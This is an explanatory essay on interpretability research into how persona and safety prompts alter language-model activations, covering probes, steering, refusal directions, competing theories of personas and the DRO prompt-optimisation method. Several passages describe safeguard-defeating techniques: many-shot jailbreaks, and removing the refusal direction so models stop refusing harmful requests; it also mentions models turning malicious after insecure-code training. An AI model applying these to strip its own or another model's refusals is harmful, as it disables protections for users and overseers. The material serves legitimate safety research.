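# What Persona and Safety Prompts Change Inside Language Models: The Evidence from Activations

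## How researchers measure what a prompt changes inside a language model

A system prompt is text that a developer places before the user's message to a language model. A safety prompt tells the model not to help with harmful requests. A persona prompt tells it to speak or act as a particular character, role or type of person. Both can change the model's replies a good deal, and developers like them because they need no retraining. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) describes safety prompts as a common and lightweight safeguard for this reason.

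Researchers disagree about what a persona or safety prompt does inside the model. It might create something like a different character, only make one kind of reply more likely, or act as a condition that the model retrieves from the prompt again at every word. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers read and alter the numbers that the model computes in producing its reply. This requires full access to the model, so nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) with roughly 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

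### From tokens to the next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains how the transformer, the design behind most current chat models, computes these probabilities.

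The model begins by swapping each token for a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight chat model, has 28 layers and vectors of 3,584 numbers, according to Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*. Each layer adds something to a token's vector and leaves the old content in the sum. If $h_\ell$ is the vector for one token after layer $\ell$, then

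$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell .$$

This running vector is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. The MLP term (for "multi-layer perceptron") comes from a small network that works on each token separately. The attention term brings in information from other tokens. For every token, a layer computes a query, a key and a value, which are three shorter vectors. It compares the query of the current token $t$ with the keys of all tokens up to and including $t$, turns the matches into weights $\alpha_{tj}$ that sum to one, and adds up the values with those weights:

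$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{tj} v_j .$$

A token can influence later tokens only through its keys and values, and no activation depends on text that comes after it.

The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the model doesn't need to compute them twice. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains that software usually stores them in a key-value cache, and at each step the model computes a query, key and value for the newest token only. The model thus processes a system prompt once, and every later token in the conversation can draw on the result. *Prompt Cache* (2023) points out that different requests that open with the same text can also share the stored entries. This matters for any claim about lasting effects, because if a persona still affects the two-hundredth word of a reply, the model may simply have read the prompt's keys and values two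 hundred times.

After the top layer, $L$, the model turns the last token's activation into probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this step as

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L)),$$

where LN rescales the vector, the matrix $W_U$ gives every vocabulary item a score, and softmax converts the scores to probabilities.

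The parameters in all these formulas, also called weights, are set during training. A prompt changes only the activations of a particular run, not the weights, so it has no further effect on the model once software discards the conversation and its cache. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, make the same distinction between learning from context and learning by adjusting weights.

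### Why movement alone proves little

In the last formula, $W_U$ and the rescaling rule are fixed, so the final activation determines the probabilities. A prompt that changes the probabilities must therefore also change the final activation. Once researchers have shown that a persona prompt changes the model's replies, showing that it also changes the activations is not, by itself, a second finding.

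*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts produce different activations at the last token, both before and after training. Even an extra comma changes the activations, so a change alone does not imply that anything interesting happened to the reply. The informative findings are about where the change occurs, which property it encodes, whether it causes the behaviour, and whether it lasts.

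Some definitions follow from this.

- An **output-level change** is a change in which response the model is about to give, with its representation of the subject matter unchanged. A safety prompt would have this effect if the model encoded a request as exactly as harmful as before but became more likely to refuse it.
- A **representational change** is a change in how the model internally encodes content, such as what is true, good or harmful. Here the safety prompt would make the model encode the same request as more harmful, and refusal might follow from that.
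- A **persistent change** is one that continues to shape behaviour without renewal from the prompt.

Whether a prompt's effect persists is a separate question from whether the prompt changes how the model encodes harm or only makes it more inclined to refuse. A change in the encoding could disappear as soon as the model can no longer access the prompt, while a greater inclination to refuse could in principle remain.

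### Directions, projections and probes

A single entry among the thousands in an activation seldom has a clear meaning, so researchers look for directions in activation space along which some property increases. This assumes that the property is encoded roughly linearly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes this assumption as a useful approximation in some settings, not a general law.

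The commonest recipe for finding a direction is the difference in means. The researcher runs the model on two groups of inputs, $A$ and $B$, averages the activations of each group at a chosen token and layer, and subtracts:

$$v = \bar{h}_A - \bar{h}_B .$$

When $A$ contains harmful requests and $B$ contains harmless ones, the subtraction gives a candidate harmfulness direction. The same subtraction gives a trait vector when one group expresses a trait and the other suppresses it.

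The subtraction captures every average difference between the groups, including unwanted ones. If the harmful requests are longer, $v$ partly encodes length. Zheng and colleagues guarded against this by writing 100 harmful and 100 harmless "How to" questions in pairs that share a verb, with average lengths of 14.0 and 13.8 tokens. Harmfulness is harder to separate from refusal, because chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. Separating the two requires harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

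Given a direction, the projection of an activation onto it is

$$s = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert},$$

one number for how far the activation lies along $v$. Dividing by the length of $h$ as well gives the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. It is close to zero for unrelated directions in a space this large: when Zhong and Li compared a random direction with three meaningful ones in two models, no cosine reached 0.045 in size. A prompt that raises the projection has moved the activation that way. Whether the rest of the model makes any use of the movement is a further question.

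A linear probe starts from labels. In its logistic form it estimates the probability of a property $y$ from the activation:

$$P(y = 1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}} .$$

A fitting procedure picks $w$ and $b$ to minimise errors on labelled examples. The resulting $w$ is itself a direction, and it depends on the labels. Zheng and colleagues compressed the activations to four dimensions and fitted two such functions to them, one with the harmfulness of each query as its label and one with the share of 20 sampled replies that were refusals. They used the $w$ from the refusal fit as their refusal direction.

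High accuracy on new examples shows that the activations contain information about the property, but this evidence is correlational. Barez and colleagues warn that the probe may have learned to detect something that often occurs with the property instead of the property itself, and that later layers may never use the information. Low accuracy does not prove that the information is absent, because a linear formula may miss how it is encoded. A standard check is to train a second probe on random labels and see how much more accurate the real one is.

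### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with refusal on the first axis and harmfulness on the second. For some request, the activation is $(1, 2)$ without a safety prompt and $(3, 2.5)$ with it, so the prompt shifts the activation by $(2, 0.5)$. The projection on the refusal axis rises from 1 to 3, and the projection on the harmfulness axis rises from 2 to 2.5.

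Let the probability of refusal be $\sigma(x_1 - 2)$, where $x_1$ is the first coordinate. The prompt raises this probability from $\sigma(-1) \approx 0.27$ to $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. The model will now probably refuse the request instead of answering it, but its encoding of the request's harmfulness has barely moved, so the change is almost entirely at the output level.

The logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so behaviour is a poor measure of how far an activation has moved. If the request had started at $x_1 = -3$, the same shift of 2 would have raised the probability of refusal only from about 0.01 to 0.05, and an experimenter counting refusals might have concluded that the prompt did nothing. Bigelow and colleagues use the same curve to link internal evidence to persona behaviour. In their model, examples in the prompt and vectors added to the activations both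 contribute to a sum inside $\sigma$, so behaviour changes little at first and then abruptly as the sum grows.

The example also simplifies by using perpendicular axes, whereas directions in real models may overlap. If the harmfulness direction were $(0.6, 0.8)$, a pure refusal shift of $(2, 0)$ would raise the harmfulness projection by 1.2, and someone relying on projections would wrongly report a change in how the model represents harmfulness. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average cosine of around 0.1 between the two directions in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The overlap can therefore be small, but researchers need to measure it each time.

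### Steering and projection removal

Projections and probes only read. To find out whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers change the activation in the middle of a run. Steering adds a multiple of a vector:

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. In the example, adding $(2, 0)$ to the unprompted activation gives $(3, 2)$ and a refusal probability of 0.73, with no safety prompt in sight. A shift along the refusal axis is therefore sufficient for the behaviour.

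Sufficiency shows that the direction can produce refusals, but not whether the prompt produces them that way. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) says that steering finds a "control handle", whereas claiming that a model represents a concept means claiming that the computation runs through an internal variable. The handle also may not be unique. In the example, adding $(2, 5)$ raises harmfulness far more than adding $(2, 0)$ but raises refusal by exactly the same amount, because the harmfulness coordinate is not in the formula. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) proves this point generally and reports experiments on five traits and two model families in which adding a perturbation at right angles to a steering vector made no detectable difference to behaviour.

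Failed steering is also hard to interpret, because a weak effect may reflect a poor estimate of the direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) traces much of the failure to the examples used to compute the vector. Steering is less reliable when the activation differences vary in direction from one pair of examples to the next, or when the activations of the two groups overlap.

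A well-designed steering experiment can help distinguish a change in a model's judgement of a request from a change only in its inclination to refuse, although both normally produce the same words. Zhao and colleagues appended a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For a harmless request, the ordinary answer is "No", which is also the sort of word that opens a refusal. Steering along the harmfulness direction flipped answers to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left them at "No". This is the expected pattern if the harmfulness vector alters how the model encodes the request and the refusal vector alters the response. The results come from three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

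Projection removal works the other way round. It deletes the part of the activation that lies along a direction, here scaled to length one and written $\hat{v}$:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v} .$$

This tests mediation, that is, whether a prompt's effect passes through the direction. Removing the refusal component from the prompted activation gives $(0, 2.5)$ and a refusal probability of $\sigma(-2) \approx 0.12$. This is below the unprompted run's 0.27 because the removal also deletes the refusal component that was present without the prompt. The proper comparison therefore applies the removal to both runs. The unprompted activation becomes $(0, 2)$, which also gives 0.12, so the prompt's effect of 46 percentage points disappears. Removing the harmfulness component from both runs leaves the probabilities unchanged at 0.27 and 0.73. In this toy model, the prompt changes the refusal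 probability only through the refusal direction.

A gentler test replaces the component instead of deleting it. The researcher copies the refusal coordinate from the unprompted run into the prompted one, which gives $(1, 2.5)$ and a probability of 0.27. Barez and colleagues call this kind of swap activation patching. It keeps the activation closer to values the model actually produces.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) made it standard to study refusal by both adding and removing a vector. Adding the vector made chat models refuse harmless instructions, and removing it at every layer and token largely stopped them from refusing harmful ones.

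Removing a direction can give misleading results. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) notes that the altered activation may not be meaningful, and reports a model that began producing nonsense after the removal. Such a model does not refuse, so refusals can fall because the model is damaged, even if the direction does not mediate refusal. To check for this, Zhong and Li remove a random direction at the same layer as a control and count incoherent replies separately. If the behaviour survives the removal, the model may still have been using the direction, since models often carry the same information along several routes.

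### Why the token and the layer matter

Each of these measurements requires choosing a token and a layer, and that choice can predetermine the result. The model computes the next word directly from the top-layer activation at the last input token, using the softmax formula above, so any change to the first word of the reply must show up there. That activation is useful for detecting changes in the output but risky as evidence of anything else, because it may reflect little more than the fact that the model is about to write "Sorry".

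Middle-layer activations affect the next word only indirectly, through later layers or through the keys and values that later tokens read. The top-layer activation of an earlier token has no influence on the reply, because attention in each layer takes its input from the layer below and there is no layer above the top one. So if a safety prompt changes how a middle layer encodes the user's request, that change affects the reply only if later computation carries it forward, and researchers have to intervene on the activations to find out whether it does.

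There is some evidence that middle layers are the better place to look for content. Barez and colleagues describe the Jacobian lens, a method that decodes an activation into the words it tends to promote later on. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger closed model from Anthropic, the decoded concepts were most informative between roughly 38% and 92% of the way through the layers. They were noisy in earlier layers and converged on the model's output in later ones.

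Zhao and colleagues got different results depending on which token's activations they read. A chat template adds a few markers after the user's last word to signal the end of the user's turn, and earlier studies had mostly read the last of these markers. Zhao and colleagues compared it with the last token of the request itself, using harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the request, the activations mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the final marker, they grouped by whether the model was going to refuse (in Llama 2, only in the later layers). Leaving out the markers also lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests, from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2.

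Zheng and colleagues had measured activations at the last input token in the top layer, because they thought these captured both how the model understands a query and how it will respond. The later result gives some reason to doubt that one measurement can capture both. A direction computed from harmful and harmless requests at the final marker may be mostly a refusal direction, whatever its label. A safety prompt that moves activations along it would then be weak evidence about how the model recognizes harm.

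Activations read from the input, at either token, also can't show whether a prompt's effect persists, because they are taken before the reply begins. To test persistence, researchers need activations from tokens further into the reply and a way to stop those tokens from accessing the prompt's stored keys and values.

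## Three views of what persona and safety prompts do

Three descriptions of what a prompt does recur in the literature. The short names used here are for convenience and are not the researchers' own.

- On the **character view**, a prompt selects a character that the model represents internally, and the reply follows from that character's traits.
- On the **role-play view**, a prompt changes what the model writes, while its representations of the subject matter stay mostly as they were.
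- On the **conditioning view**, there is no separate character state. The prompt stays in the context and conditions each new token.

### The character view

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the fullest statement of the character view, although it credits the basic idea to earlier writers. The argument starts with pre-training, when a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Much of that text is by or about people, so predicting it well requires some model of what people want and know. One of the paper's examples is a story that a pre-trained Claude model continued. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he is after the same job. A plausible next sentence has to reflect both that David wants the job and that Linda doesn't know this. Marks and colleagues use the term "personas" for the characters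 that a model learns to simulate, and compare the model to an author.

Developers then train the model further to answer as a helpful "Assistant". On this account, that training refines one character, and the model continues to simulate. Marks and colleagues argue that the model has to maintain a psychological model of the Assistant to simulate it, including its traits, preferences, goals and beliefs.

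Prompts enter through the formal statement of the persona selection model. Pre-training teaches the model a distribution over personas, and later training updates this distribution, with the training examples as evidence. The result is still a distribution, so text that arrives at run time can narrow it further. If $c$ stands for a character, $x$ for the text so far and $w$ for the next token, one can write the idea as

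$$P(w \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\,P(w \mid x, c), \qquad P(c \mid x) \propto P(x \mid c)\,P(c).$$

The prompt is part of $x$. It changes the probabilities of the characters, and through them the probabilities of the next token.

Many-shot jailbreaks are prompts that list many cases of the Assistant complying with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues explain them by treating the list as overwhelming evidence about what the Assistant is like. For example, suppose a model starts with a probability of 1% for an Assistant that complies with every request and 99% for one that refuses harmful requests. If each example of harmful compliance in the prompt is nine times as likely to come from the compliant character as from the other, each example multiplies the odds of the compliant character by nine. Its probability rises to 45% after two examples and 88% after three. This sudden rise also fits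 Bigelow and colleagues' logistic curve, because each example adds the same amount to the logarithm of the odds.

Some of Marks and colleagues' evidence comes from surprising effects of training. Models trained to write insecure code have later expressed a wish to harm humans, though nobody trained them to. The two behaviours have little subject matter in common, but a person who secretly sabotages code is more likely than most to be malicious. Writing insecure code on request is not a sign of malice, and the broad change in behaviour did not appear when researchers kept the code the same but changed the training prompts to ask for it explicitly.

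Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside models. Researchers have found features (directions that stand for recognisable concepts) that are active when people in pre-training text are sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. Adding these features to a model's activations makes the Assistant behave the same way. System prompts, examples in the context and training data can all move activations along the same trait vectors. Marks and colleagues take this as a sign that prompting and training both change which persona the model simulates.

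Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) describe the view geometrically in *The Assistant Axis*. They instructed models to play 275 roles, averaged the activations over the replies for each role, and found that a fairly small number of directions accounted for most of the differences between roles. The default Assistant lies near one end of the main direction of variation. They define the Assistant Axis as the direction from the average of the played roles to the default Assistant. In their account, a persona prompt moves the model to another region of a "persona space" that existed before post-training. They suggest that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant's region, which would explain how a few lines of text can move them out of it.

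*R$^2$A* (2026) goes further and posits a continuous hidden state, $z$, that represents the persona as it applies to the task at hand. The task and the persona description together select $z$, which then organises the entire reply. If this is right, the activations should contain something that the prompt sets and the reply depends on.

### The role-play view

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, also describe chat models as playing characters, but they are much more reluctant to say that anything inside the model has a character's beliefs or aims. In their account, the text that precedes a conversation describes a speaker and often includes sample dialogue. The model continues this text in the most plausible way given its training data, which is usually to say what someone who fits the description would say, so the model plays that part.

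The role-play view lets people use words like "believes" and "wants" without taking them literally. Suppose a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup outputs the claim that France are the world champions. A person who said this might sincerely believe it, but Shanahan and colleagues say the model is playing a helpful, knowledgeable person from 2018, who would have believed it. They apply the same reasoning to threats, declarations of love and apparent fear of being switched off. In their view, a jailbreak does not reveal the model's true voice, because the model is role-playing "all the way down" and has no such voice.

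Shanahan and colleagues think the comparison with an actor is only partly right, because an actor studies one part in advance. They propose instead a "superposition" of characters, meaning a distribution over all the characters that fit the conversation so far. They illustrate it with the game of twenty questions. A model told to think of an object makes each answer fit the earlier ones, without committing to an object. If the player gives up and asks for the object several times from the same point in the game, the model will sometimes name different objects. All of them fit the earlier answers, so the model can't have settled on one at the start. Shanahan and colleagues think the conversation narrows down a role in the same way, and can also overwrite it.

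Parts of the account can also be tested. When a model makes something up, its answers vary widely if one regenerates them many times. When it plays an honest speaker but has the wrong information in its weights, it gives much the same answer each time. When it plays a deceiver, its answers may also be stable within one conversation, but they change with what the listener knows. In one example, the model plays a dishonest car dealer with two buyers. The first knows a car's mileage but not its age, and the second knows its age but not its mileage. To play the part well, the model has to lie to the first buyer about the age and to the second about the mileage.

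The example also suggests why role-play might leave a model's representations of the facts unchanged. A model that tells each buyer a different lie still needs the true age and mileage to distinguish lies from true statements. Shanahan and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and they say they take no position on whether a model represents its characters internally.

A model playing Aristotle will say that the Sun goes round the Earth. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) conclude that prompted role-play mostly doesn't change the model's internal representation of what is true. They call such role-play "shallow" and describe the model as playing "a character it knows it is playing". They use "belief" as shorthand for what linear probes read from the activations, together with whether the model defends a claim under challenge and reasons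 from it. They do not mean that a model literally holds beliefs.

Both papers are about personas, so extending the view to safety prompts requires an inference. If a persona prompt can make a model assert something it encodes as false, a safety prompt could likewise change the model's output without changing what it encodes.

### The conditioning view

On the conditioning view, a persona prompt changes the replies only because the model can draw on the prompt again at every token, through the stored keys and values. If the prompt describes a pirate, the replies sound like one consistent speaker because the same description conditions all of them, and the model doesn't need to store a separate representation of the pirate.

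The closest published statement to this view is in *As X, Do Y* (Xu, 2026), which studies prompts such as "As a senior software engineer, review this design" in three models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Xu concludes that a persona's contribution to a reply of many tokens is spread across the prompt and the key-value cache. A single vector in the residual stream, even one taken from a run with the persona prompt, cannot replace the persona text.

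The rest of the conditioning view is inference. Xu does not deny that a character state exists, and the conclusion is compatible with one. A vector at one token could fail to replace the prompt because the model represents the character across the keys and values of many tokens. Extending the view to safety prompts, or to models twenty times larger, is also inference.

Two arguments suggest that a model could behave like a character without representing one internally. First, the twenty-questions game shows that a model can give consistent answers without having settled on anything in advance, and consistency is the main reason to suppose there is a character behind a reply. Second, the formula from two sections ago can express any set of next-token probabilities as a weighted average over characters, whether or not the model computes the weights. It could therefore describe a model's behaviour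 perfectly even if no activation represented a character.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports a related argument by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation with a model to the next. Birch concludes that the character on the other side of the conversation is a "persisting interlocutor illusion". Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries much richer information than the transcript. By their count, when Llama 3 70B processes the 101st token of a text, 64,000 connections link it to the 100 earlier tokens (8 heads in each of 80 layers, for each earlier token), and each connection carries a signal of 128 numbers.

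I think the disagreement is narrower than it looks.

The transcript and the weights determine every stored key and value, so software could delete the cache and recompute it. It remains open whether those keys and values encode a character or only the text from which the model works out each next token afresh.

### What each view predicts

Four tests can help tell the three views apart. The predictions below are derived from those views, and few of their proponents have stated them in this form.

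| Test | Character view | Role-play view | Conditioning view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of harm | Activations move along character directions, and refusal changes as a result. The encoding of harm may or may not change. | The inclination to refuse changes. The encoding of harm stays the same. | Either may change, but only while the model can access the prompt. |
| Trait directions | Related traits move together across unrelated questions, and steering along them reproduces the behaviour without the prompt. | Activations move mainly where the model prepares the character's words. | Activations move, but no single vector can replace the prompt. |
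| Persistence without the prompt | If one state organises the whole reply, the effect outlasts access to the prompt. | No firm prediction. | The effect falls to what the wording of the reply so far would produce by itself. |
| Representations of truth | The model represents what the character believes. Its encoding of truth may follow. | The encoding of truth stays the same, even when the model asserts falsehoods. | Any change disappears when the model loses access to the prompt. |

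The role-play view makes the most specific prediction about recognition of harm. It would be wrong about a safety prompt that clearly raised the projection on the harmfulness direction at the end of the user's request, if this increase caused the extra refusals. The character view is more flexible, because an author can write a cruel character and still know what cruelty is. But it does predict that if a safety prompt works by selecting a more cautious Assistant, removing the activation component that encodes the caution should also remove the prompt's effect on refusals.

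Trait directions are less useful for telling the views apart, because all three views predict that activations change when the reply changes. The character view also predicts that a prompt mentioning one trait should shift others that tend to go with it in people, much as training on insecure code also made models malicious. An advocate of role-play can answer that those traits also go together in text, so a model imitating the text would show them together too. A shift in the middle layers that occurs before the reply starts and causes changes in many different answers would support the character view more than a change confined to the next few words would.

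A test of whether a prompt's effect persists has to account for the reply, which can sustain the persona without the prompt. Suppose a model has written fifty words as a pirate, and an experimenter then blocks all access to the prompt's keys and values. The next word may still sound like a pirate's, because the fifty words are good evidence that a pirate is speaking. A fair comparison needs a second run in which the model reads the same fifty words but has never had the prompt. If the first run continues to sound more like a pirate, the keys and values of those fifty words must carry something from the prompt that their wording doesn't. We would expect this difference if there is a single state of the kind that *R$^2$A* posits, but not under a strict conditioning view. The persona selection model is compatible with either result, since it treats the prompt as evidence and doesn't specify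 how long the language model retains what it inferred from it.

The author in Marks and colleagues' account has to represent both what is true and what each character believes, and these can differ. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements may detect only what is true. If its readings stay the same under a persona prompt, that supports the claim that the model's encoding of truth hasn't changed, but it doesn't show that the model has no representation of the character's beliefs. If the readings follow the character, that counts against the role-play view for that prompt. The conditioning view allows both outcomes and predicts only that any change will end once the model can no longer access the prompt.

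### Mixed positions

Few of these researchers hold purely one view. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is, and they discuss several ways it could fall short. In one, the model simulates characters, but training also adds something like a content filter that the simulated text has to pass through. A safety prompt that acted on this filter would affect only the output, even if the model otherwise fit the character view. In another, one persona plays a second one, as when an ordinary Assistant pretends to be someone else. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports something similar in Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model. The personas it played on instruction kept much of an internal core associated with the Assistant, while characters in stories it wrote were much less closely related to the Assistant. A model prompted to be a pirate might therefore really change character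 while still being the Assistant playing a role.

Sturgeon and colleagues in turn borrow from the character view, suggesting that fine-tuning a model on a character's answers "merely points it at a character it already contains". They also report that some heavier forms of training do change what a model represents as true. Shanahan and colleagues limit their account to models that haven't been fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, and warn that the distinction between the model and its characters may start to break down after such training. Nearly all the models in the internal experiments are chat models that have had further training of some kind, so Shanahan and colleagues' account may not apply to them without changes.

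The views also partly answer different questions. The character and role-play views describe what a prompt changes, while the conditioning view mainly describes what sustains the change. So a model could represent a character in full and still depend on the prompt to renew it at every token. Only the claim that no character state exists contradicts the character view directly.

Different prompts may also work differently in the same model. "Do not help with harmful requests" specifies a behaviour without describing a character, so it may do little more than make the model more likely to refuse. A page-long biography of Darwin gives the model much more information about a character, from which it could infer opinions that the page never mentions. "You are a careful and responsible assistant" is both a safety prompt and a persona prompt. An experiment on one of these prompts is therefore weak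 evidence about the others, even in the same model and at the same layer.

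## Do safety prompts improve recognition of harm or raise the tendency to refuse?

An effective safety prompt makes a model refuse harmful requests more often. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues proposed two possible explanations, here called the recognition hypothesis and the refusal hypothesis. The recognition hypothesis is that models distinguish harmful from harmless requests poorly and safety prompts help them do it better, which would be a change in the model's representations. The refusal hypothesis is that models already distinguish them well enough and safety prompts raise the probability of refusal, which would be a change at the output level.

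### Eight models and 200 questions

Zheng and colleagues tested eight 7-billion-parameter chat models: Llama 2, CodeLlama, Vicuna, Orca-2, and two versions each of Mistral and OpenChat. Only Llama 2 and CodeLlama had gone through extensive safety training. The study used the 100 matched pairs of questions described earlier, such as one about capturing a person and one about capturing moments on a family trip. Each model answered every question 20 times without a safety prompt and 20 times with each of three safety prompts. The first was the official Llama 2 prompt, which asks for helpful answers and lists kinds of harmful content to avoid. The second was only the first two sentences of that prompt, and the third was a slightly modified version of Mistral's official prompt.

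The prompts reduced compliance with harmful questions, though unevenly. Orca-2 complied with 54% of these questions without a prompt and 2% with the Llama 2 prompt. The older Mistral model's compliance fell from 65% to 20% with the Llama 2 prompt but only to 55% with the shortened version. Llama 2 never complied with a harmful question under any condition, so the prompts could not improve on that, and its official prompt raised the share of harmless questions it refused from 4% to 21%. The same prompt raised false refusals from 6% to 20% in CodeLlama and from 1% to 8% in Vicuna.

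These percentages appear to count a question if at least one of its 20 replies went wrong, because the rates for individual replies are much lower. For example, Vicuna complied with 21% of the harmful questions but in only 59 of 2,000 replies (about 3%).

Zheng and colleagues recorded the top-layer activation of the last input token for every question, with and without each safety prompt. They plotted the activations on the first two principal components, the directions along which the activations varied most. Harmful and harmless questions already formed largely separate groups without a safety prompt, and adding one did not noticeably separate them further. All three prompts moved the activations in similar ways, usually with some movement along the refusal direction. Harmless questions moved that way too, which fits the rise in false refusals. Zheng and colleagues therefore rejected the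 recognition hypothesis and accepted the refusal hypothesis.

The evidence for the refusal hypothesis is weaker than it looks. The researchers fitted the refusal direction to the models' refusal rates, using activations from the layer that feeds the output, so a prompt that makes refusals more common will almost inevitably move activations in that direction. The plot would look much the same if the prompt had made an earlier layer encode the question as more harmful, and this had led to the refusal. The movement alone therefore can't show whether the prompt changed how harmful the model encodes the question as being or only what the model is about to write.

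The finding against the recognition hypothesis is more informative, since nothing in the method guaranteed it. But the questions were easy enough that nearly anyone could sort them, and if a model already separates two groups well, a prompt has little room to improve the separation. Zheng and colleagues note that real requests can be ambiguous. The plots also show only part of the activations, since the first two components account for 55% of the variance in Llama 2 and just 23% in CodeLlama. The separation with and without a prompt was compared only by looking at these plots. This test could have missed a modest improvement in recognition on difficult requests.

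### Training a better safety prompt

Zheng and colleagues used the refusal direction to build Directed Representation Optimization (DRO), a method for improving safety prompts. DRO adjusts the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The adjusted vectors no longer have to match any words in the vocabulary.

The method begins by fixing a small space in which to measure movement. If $x$ is the top-layer activation of the last input token, $a$ is the centre of the data and the columns of $V$ are the first four principal components, then

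$$g(x) = V^\top (x - a)$$

gives four coordinates. A logistic regression fitted to the refusal rates then supplies a refusal score:

$$f_r(x) = w_r^\top g(x) + b_r .$$

Next, DRO compares the activation $x_\theta$ under the adjusted prompt $\theta$ with the activation $x_0$ under the original wording. Let $\Delta_r = f_r(x_\theta) - f_r(x_0)$ be the change in refusal score, and let the label $l$ be 1 for a harmful question and 0 for a harmless one. The loss for that question is

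$$\mathcal{L}_r = -\,l \log \sigma(\Delta_r) - (1-l)\log\bigl(1 - \sigma(\Delta_r)\bigr).$$

At the start, $\Delta_r$ is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69, for every question. If an adjustment raises the refusal score by 2, the loss falls to 0.13 for a harmful question but rises to 2.13 for a harmless one. Minimising the loss therefore pushes harmful questions towards refusal and harmless ones away from it.

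DRO adds a second term, $\mathcal{L}_h$, with the same form but a score fitted to harmfulness labels instead of refusal rates. A third term, $\mathcal{L}_U$, penalises movement in all the dimensions that the four coordinates leave out, so that the prompt doesn't damage the model's other abilities. The total is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_r + \mathcal{L}_h + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_U, \qquad \beta = 0.001 .$$

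Training used only the original 200 questions and took 160 steps per prompt.

Zheng and colleagues tested the result on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, which are phrased as commands instead of questions. On average, the eight models complied with 49.4% of the requests without a prompt, 10.3% with the ordinary Llama 2 prompt and 1.4% after DRO. On a fresh set of harmless questions, false refusals fell from 7.1% with the ordinary prompt to 2.0% after DRO. General quality stayed about the same, with a judge preferring the models' answers to those of an older OpenAI model 62.5% of the time before DRO and 63.5% after.

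DRO prompts reduced both compliance with harmful questions and refusal of harmless ones. A prompt that only made the models more inclined to refuse could not have done both, so DRO prompts made refusal depend more on whether a question was harmful. They may not have improved recognition of harm, though, because the models could already separate harmful from harmless questions, and the method used training labels to determine which ones to push towards refusal.

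With $\mathcal{L}_r$ removed from the loss, compliance on AdvBench was 10.0%, almost the same as with the ordinary prompt, but with $\mathcal{L}_h$ removed it was 0.5%. So training a prompt to sharpen the harmfulness score barely reduced compliance unless it also changed the refusal score. This seems to favour the refusal hypothesis, but both scores come from the top layer, where the activation's only remaining effect is on the next word. The comparison might not show an important change in how the middle layers represent harmfulness.

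Converting the optimised prompts back into words reveals little about what the optimisation changed. When the researchers replaced each adjusted vector with the nearest token in the vocabulary, 18 of the 24 prompts matched the original text, and the other six differed only slightly.

### Discriminability and the threshold for refusal

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, uses reply counts like these to measure separately how well someone distinguishes two kinds of case and how readily they say "yes" to either.

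Suppose that every request gives a model some amount of evidence for refusing, and that the model refuses when this evidence exceeds a threshold. The evidence varies along a normal curve for harmless requests and along another curve, equally wide but with a higher average, for harmful ones. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the discriminability $d'$. The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them is the criterion $c$. If $H$ is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and $F$ is the share of harmless ones that it refuses, then

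$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[z(H) + z(F)\bigr],$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A lower $c$ means that the model refuses more readily. In the simplest case, better recognition would raise $d'$, while a greater inclination to refuse would lower $c$ and leave $d'$ where it was.

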